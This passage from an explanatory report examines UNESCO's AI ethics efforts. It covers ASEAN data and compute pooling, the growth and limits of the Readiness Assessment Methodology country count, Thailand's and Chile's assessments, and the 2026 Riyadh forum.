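The Thaiger also reports a three-part proposal for the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The article credits only the first part to Khodeli by name.

He wanted ASEAN countries to work together on computing and cloud capacity, because many AI systems need a lot of it and each country has little. The article also argues that they should make their data compatible and share it across borders. More data allows developers to build more accurate models, so small countries are at a disadvantage, and a regional collection would represent more of the region's people. Finally, the article recommends that the countries align their policies, so that talent and technology do not move to whichever country has the loosest rules.

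Other organisations have described the same problems. The OECD's *A dynamic dialogue with Southeast Asia* reports that workshop participants listed a shortage of good data in local languages, limited ways of sharing data and reliance on foreign computing providers. *Harnessing AI for ASEAN's Future*, from ERIA, a research institute that advises the bloc, found that only six ASEAN members had explicit AI strategies, and that fragmented policies and incompatible datasets were holding back work across borders. It recommended aligning AI policies through ASEAN's planned digital economy agreement, since governments were already negotiating it.

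Pooling would help some tasks more than others. Crop disease records from Thailand could improve a model for farmers in Cambodia, where the climate and crops are similar, but a large collection of Thai text would be less useful for a system that has to work in Khmer. Medical records would be valuable but hard to share because each country has its own privacy rules. Countries that shared computing would have to decide where to put the data centre. The host would control its electricity supply and the laws that apply to it, so the other countries would have to trust the host.

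Khodeli's other interview gives a reason to doubt that they would. He told the South China Morning Post that countries had their own priorities for now, with some stressing "security" and others "access to AI". A government worried about security will be reluctant to keep its citizens' data in a neighbour's data centre, while one that mainly wants access has more to gain from sharing. Wisit Wisitsora-At, the top civil servant in Thailand's digital ministry, said the country would not take sides between the United States and China and would try to develop its own AI ecosystem. The policy part of the proposal may be the easiest to start with, because governments can agree on similar rules without handing anything over.

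### "Not a talk shop"

Khodeli also defended the forum, telling the South China Morning Post that it was "not a talk shop" but "a workshop for members to exchange notes". A key aim was to discuss the RAM, which more than 70 countries had used or were using. The closed session for supervisors fits his description, though the ministers' speeches about their national ambitions fit it less well.

Neither the United States nor China sent a government delegation to the workshop, The Star reports, although a US representative had spoken at Kranj the year before. OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, were also absent. But Zeng came from Beijing, and The Thaiger lists Microsoft, Salesforce and SAP among the businesses taking part. Microsoft and Salesforce had signed the Kranj agreement.

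This matters for both priorities Khodeli named. Countries that wanted access to AI depended on decisions about prices, languages and exports that companies and governments outside the forum were making. Countries worried about security faced a rivalry between the US and China that the forum could do little to ease. US lawmakers from both parties had just introduced a bill to ban federal agencies from using AI tools linked to China, such as DeepSeek.

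The governments in Bangkok could still make progress without them. Governments decide which AI systems their ministries buy, how officials use them and what happens when a system makes a mistake. A health ministry can put the questions in the EIA to every bidder, whether or not the bidder's executives attend UNESCO's meetings. But it would need the developer's cooperation to find out how the model was trained, and if a small country insists on an answer, the company may prefer to lose the sale.

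## Testing the reported progress, from Bangkok to Riyadh

In Bangkok, Khodeli asked for action. UNESCO's main evidence that governments are acting is the number of countries using the RAM. That number has risen since 2024, but it includes governments at very different stages.

### What the country count includes

Some of the figures come from outside the forums. One is in TNO's *The Netherlands scores well on UNESCO recommendation for ethical use of AI* (2025), an article the Dutch research organisation published seven weeks before the Bangkok meeting. UNESCO (2025) gave another that November in a paper for the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development.

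| Date | Countries | What they were doing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | about 50 | taking part in the RAM | GOV.SI |
| May 2025 | over 60 | preparing an assessment | TNO |
| June 2025 | over 70 | had used the RAM or were using it | South China Morning Post |
| November 2025 | over 70 | carrying out the RAM | UNESCO |

About 20 countries joined in the 21 months after the Kranj forum, far short of the 150 more that the Slovenian government had expected. That is still a decent rise for voluntary work that takes up a lot of officials' time, but at that rate UNESCO would need roughly ten more years to reach all its members. Xinhua's reports on the Riyadh opening do not give a newer total. The total may be slightly higher now, since Kazakhstan launched its assessment in May 2026, according to AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO’s AI Readiness Assessment Methodology*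 (2026).

The number also depends on donors. According to UNESCO, the Patrick McGovern Foundation has funded projects in 15 countries, Japan in 24 and the European Union in 18. If the lists don't overlap, these donors have paid for 57 assessments, most of the total. Governments still have to provide staff and open their ministries to questions. But accepting a free assessment shows less commitment than paying for one, and a fall in donations would slow the number's growth even if governments remained just as interested.

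None of the four figures separates countries that have finished from those that have just begun. Kazakhstan was just starting in May 2026. Chile was the first country to publish its report, and the Netherlands was the first in Europe to complete one. India published its report at an international AI summit in New Delhi in 2026, after consulting more than 600 people, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment*. The Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory* (2026), a think tank's register of AI policy documents, also lists published reports for Ghana, Ukraine, Colombia, the Philippines, Nigeria and Thailand.

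Unusually, Egypt finished its assessment and put the recommendations into its national AI strategy for 2025–2030 before the public could read the report, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt, UNESCO launch 2025 AI readiness report*. This is closer to the action Khodeli wants than an unread report on a website. But until Egypt publishes the report, outsiders cannot tell which recommendations the government accepted and which it dropped.

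UNESCO could easily report these stages separately. The UN Development Programme's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) does so for the agency's own national AI assessments, counting 26 complete and 10 under way.

### Thailand's assessment

Thailand had finished its assessment by 2025, the year it hosted the forum. In its acknowledgements, UNESCO's *Thailand Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) thanks Khodeli and two colleagues from the ethics of AI team, Lihui Xu and James Wright, for their guidance. The European Union paid for the work.

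The National Science and Technology Development Agency and its electronics and computing centre gathered the data and coordinated the ministries. The Thailand Development Research Institute, a policy institute, consulted people outside government and worked on the recommendations. The team interviewed and surveyed more than 30 institutions, including companies, universities and civil society groups, and held workshops to check the results.

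The science agency had an interest in the outcome because it had issued some of Thailand's guidelines on AI ethics, and the ministry it acted for had helped write the national AI strategy. Even so, the report calls the implementation of ethical AI "fragmented" and the state's capacity to oversee AI "nascent".

The most serious findings are legal. Thailand's data protection law gives people no right to object to automated decisions about them. Public bodies don't have to tell people when they use AI to make decisions. Public purchasing law does not require anyone to check an AI system for ethical or human rights problems before the state buys it, which is the gap the EIA is meant to fill.

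It is also doubtful that Thailand has enough people to do the checking, since only 0.5% of its civil servants are technical staff.

Another finding is probably less impressive than it looks. According to the report, 18% of firms use AI and a further 74% are preparing to adopt it, which would leave only 8% with no plans. More likely, the survey reached firms with an interest in AI, or "preparing" included some fairly vague intentions.

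The report makes 22 recommendations in six groups: law, institutions, training, inclusion, investment and research. Some are easy to check. For example, the report recommends that Thailand raise its spending on research and development from 1.21% of GDP to 2.5% by 2030, more than doubling the share in about five years. Others, such as strengthening legal safeguards for human rights, are harder to check because either a new law or a small amendment to an old one could count. The report also recommends a guideline on public purchasing, which agencies might be free to ignore.

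It is unclear how many of these recommendations the government has carried out. Of the announcements from the Bangkok forum, the planned AI Governance Practice Centre matches a recommendation to set up national AI governance and promote international cooperation, and the $15.4 billion for infrastructure matches one to encourage such investment. Neither announcement gives people a right to object to an automated decision. Thailand also made both announcements in the same year as the report, and governments do not usually plan spending on that scale in a few months, so it may well have done the same without the RAM.

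The report also recommends a mechanism to monitor the national AI strategy. This would be a good place to start, because the government would have to say each year what it had done.

Thailand's assessment would have added one to UNESCO's total regardless of what it found or whether anyone acted on it. The total is good evidence that many governments will let others examine their AI policies, which is worth something because UNESCO can't force them to. But it isn't evidence that a Thai citizen is any better off when an algorithm denies them a benefit.

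### Whether assessments change anything

Chile is UNESCO's main example of a country that acted after its assessment. UNESCO reports that Chile then passed a cybersecurity law and set up an agency to enforce it. The government also wrote a technical standard for open data and a strategy for managing public data, and relaunched its open data website.

The data measures match the assessment's finding that ministries coordinated poorly and struggled to share information securely. The cybersecurity law is weaker evidence, because most governments want one regardless of AI. The assessment also found that Chile had no policy on AI and the environment, and too little information about how technology affects children, women and sexual minorities. None of the steps UNESCO lists deals with these problems. But UNESCO was answering a question about open data, so Chile may have done more than the paper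 mentions.

Officials could already have looked up some of the figures in the assessments. Kenya's reports that 17% of people in rural areas are connected to the internet, compared with 44% in towns, and South Africa's that only 15% of the population has basic computer skills. Having such figures in one document may still help a minister who is asking for money. Senegal's assessment was more useful for AI policy. It found that AI farming tools trained on data from urban, French-speaking areas did not work reliably in the countryside or in local languages.

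The evidence that the RAM changes policy comes mainly from UNESCO and the participating governments. MOPAN (2025), a network of governments that reviews the international organisations its members fund, has examined UNESCO as a whole. It found that UNESCO advised governments well and had become better at influencing policy, but needed indicators of outcomes to judge its own performance. This criticism applies well to the RAM, where the usual figure measures how much work UNESCO has started.

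UNESCO is now comparing the completed assessments, following up with some of the countries and refining the method. This should help, but UNESCO will be judging its own tool with money from a foundation that paid for many of the assessments.

The McGovern Foundation funded the work in rounds, with four countries first, then five, then six, so an independent researcher could compare the first four with similar countries that were still waiting. If the first four introduced rules on buying AI sooner, the assessment probably helped. The comparison would not be conclusive, because UNESCO may have started with the most eager governments.

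The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has gone further. In February 2026 it published an index of whether countries carry out its AI principles, and the Hariri Foundation describes this index as the first of its kind. UNESCO could build something similar from the RAM's questions, but governments probably agree to the RAM partly because it does not rank countries. Officials have less reason to admit that a law doesn't work if they know their answers will decide their country's place in a ranking.

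### The Riyadh forum

The fourth forum, in September 2026, was a natural occasion to present results. Its agenda included progress since 2021, the RAM, and the financial and institutional obstacles countries had faced, according to Ajel News' *Global focus on UNESCO AI ethics forum set for Riyadh in 2026* (2026). Xinhua's *بدء أعمال منتدى اليونسكو العالمي لأخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي في الرياض* (2026), an Arabic report on the opening, reports 1,200 participants and more than 100 speakers in over 30 sessions and workshops, so the meeting was about as big as the one in Bangkok.

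Khaled El-Enany, by then UNESCO's new Director-General, said before the meeting that countries were increasingly turning the Recommendation's principles into "concrete policies, strategies and institutions", according to Alriyadh Daily's *UNESCO Director-General Values Partnership with Saudi Arabia*. His deputy, Åsa Regnér, sounded less satisfied at the opening ceremony, saying that governance "struggles to keep pace" with AI. Both could be right, since governments can write more policies every year and still fall further behind the technology.

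Regnér said the forum would explore how to put the principles into practice. Abdullah Alghamdi, president of the Saudi Data and AI Authority, also asked countries to "turn shared principles into action". Khodeli had given the same message in Bangkok 15 months earlier. Alghamdi was more specific, saying that countries would need enforceable policies, tools for managing risk, and institutions able to use them. Thailand's assessment had found the country short of all three.

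Alghamdi also said that countries should share common principles but adapt their policies to national priorities and cultures. There is a good case for adapting policies, since a country with a strong data protection regulator needs different first steps from a country without one, and the RAM exists to find such differences. But the Recommendation is based on human rights, which are supposed to apply equally everywhere, and a government could justify surveillance of its citizens by calling it a national priority.

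On the opening day, Regnér and Alghamdi co-chaired a closed meeting of more than 60 ministers and international representatives. Afterwards, Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and ICAIRE, a research centre in Riyadh, issued a joint statement calling for stronger international cooperation on AI ethics, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, UNESCO, ICAIRE Call for Stronger International Cooperation on AI Ethics* (2026). The statement was issued in the three organisers' names, so it doesn't necessarily commit the other governments at the meeting. The organisers were also not fully independent of one another, since Alghamdi chairs ICAIRE's board.

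Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the ITU, raised issues that the country assessments cover in little depth. He spoke of growing concern about AI safety and control over AI's increasing capabilities, and about the effects of data centres on energy and water supplies. Thailand's report had found little regulation of AI infrastructure's energy use. UNESCO has been working on a toolkit for AI and nature, which may help with the environmental issues.

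Money was still a problem. The UN Secretary-General has proposed a global fund of $1–3 billion to help countries build AI capacity, but the Hariri Foundation found no evidence that anyone had paid into it by September 2026.

### Saudi Arabia as host

In his opening speech, Alghamdi said that Saudi Arabia had adopted a data protection law in 2021 and AI ethics principles in 2022, in line with the Recommendation. In 2026, which it had declared its "Year of AI", it added a national framework for managing AI risks and a system of ethics labels. He also said that more than a million people had learned the basics of AI through a national scheme and over 12,000 specialists had gained accreditation.

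These are real steps, and the data protection law goes beyond what the Recommendation can require. But they have the same weakness as the RAM count, because they are lists of laws passed and people trained. The speech, as Xinhua reports it, did not cover how the police and security services use AI. Their use of AI is the harder test for any host, since the Recommendation says that AI should not be used for mass surveillance, and teaching a million people the basics of AI does not prevent that.

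Alghamdi's authority also has two jobs that can conflict. It belongs to the supervisors' network, but its president was in Riyadh to promote AI as a source of growth and competitiveness. An official in that position may hesitate to stop a harmful project that the government is proud of. Many other countries also put the ministry that promotes AI in charge of AI policy.

### The networks and Khodeli after Bangkok

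The supervisors' network is now part of UNESCO's Observatory. The Hariri Foundation calls the network the closest thing the UN system has to a direct channel between regulators. That fairly describes what it could be, but its value depends on what the regulators send each other. It is unclear whether they have begun to share incident reports, as Rotenberg proposed.

There is even less evidence about the civil society network. UNESCO's November 2025 paper reports no results for it, which is understandable after five months. The pool of advisers launched at Kranj had grown to more than 100 experts from over 30 countries, but the paper does not report how many governments they had helped, which would be a better measure of their work.

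It is not known whether Khodeli spoke in Riyadh. Xinhua's reports on the opening do not mention him, and the United Nations' *Session Program* (2026) shows a single block of time on 16 September and names no speakers. Nothing from 2026 confirms that he still heads the Ethics of AI Unit. UNESCO's November 2025 paper lists his colleague Lihui Xu as the contact for the Recommendation, but that does not mean Khodeli had left, since heads of unit often delegate enquiries to their staff.
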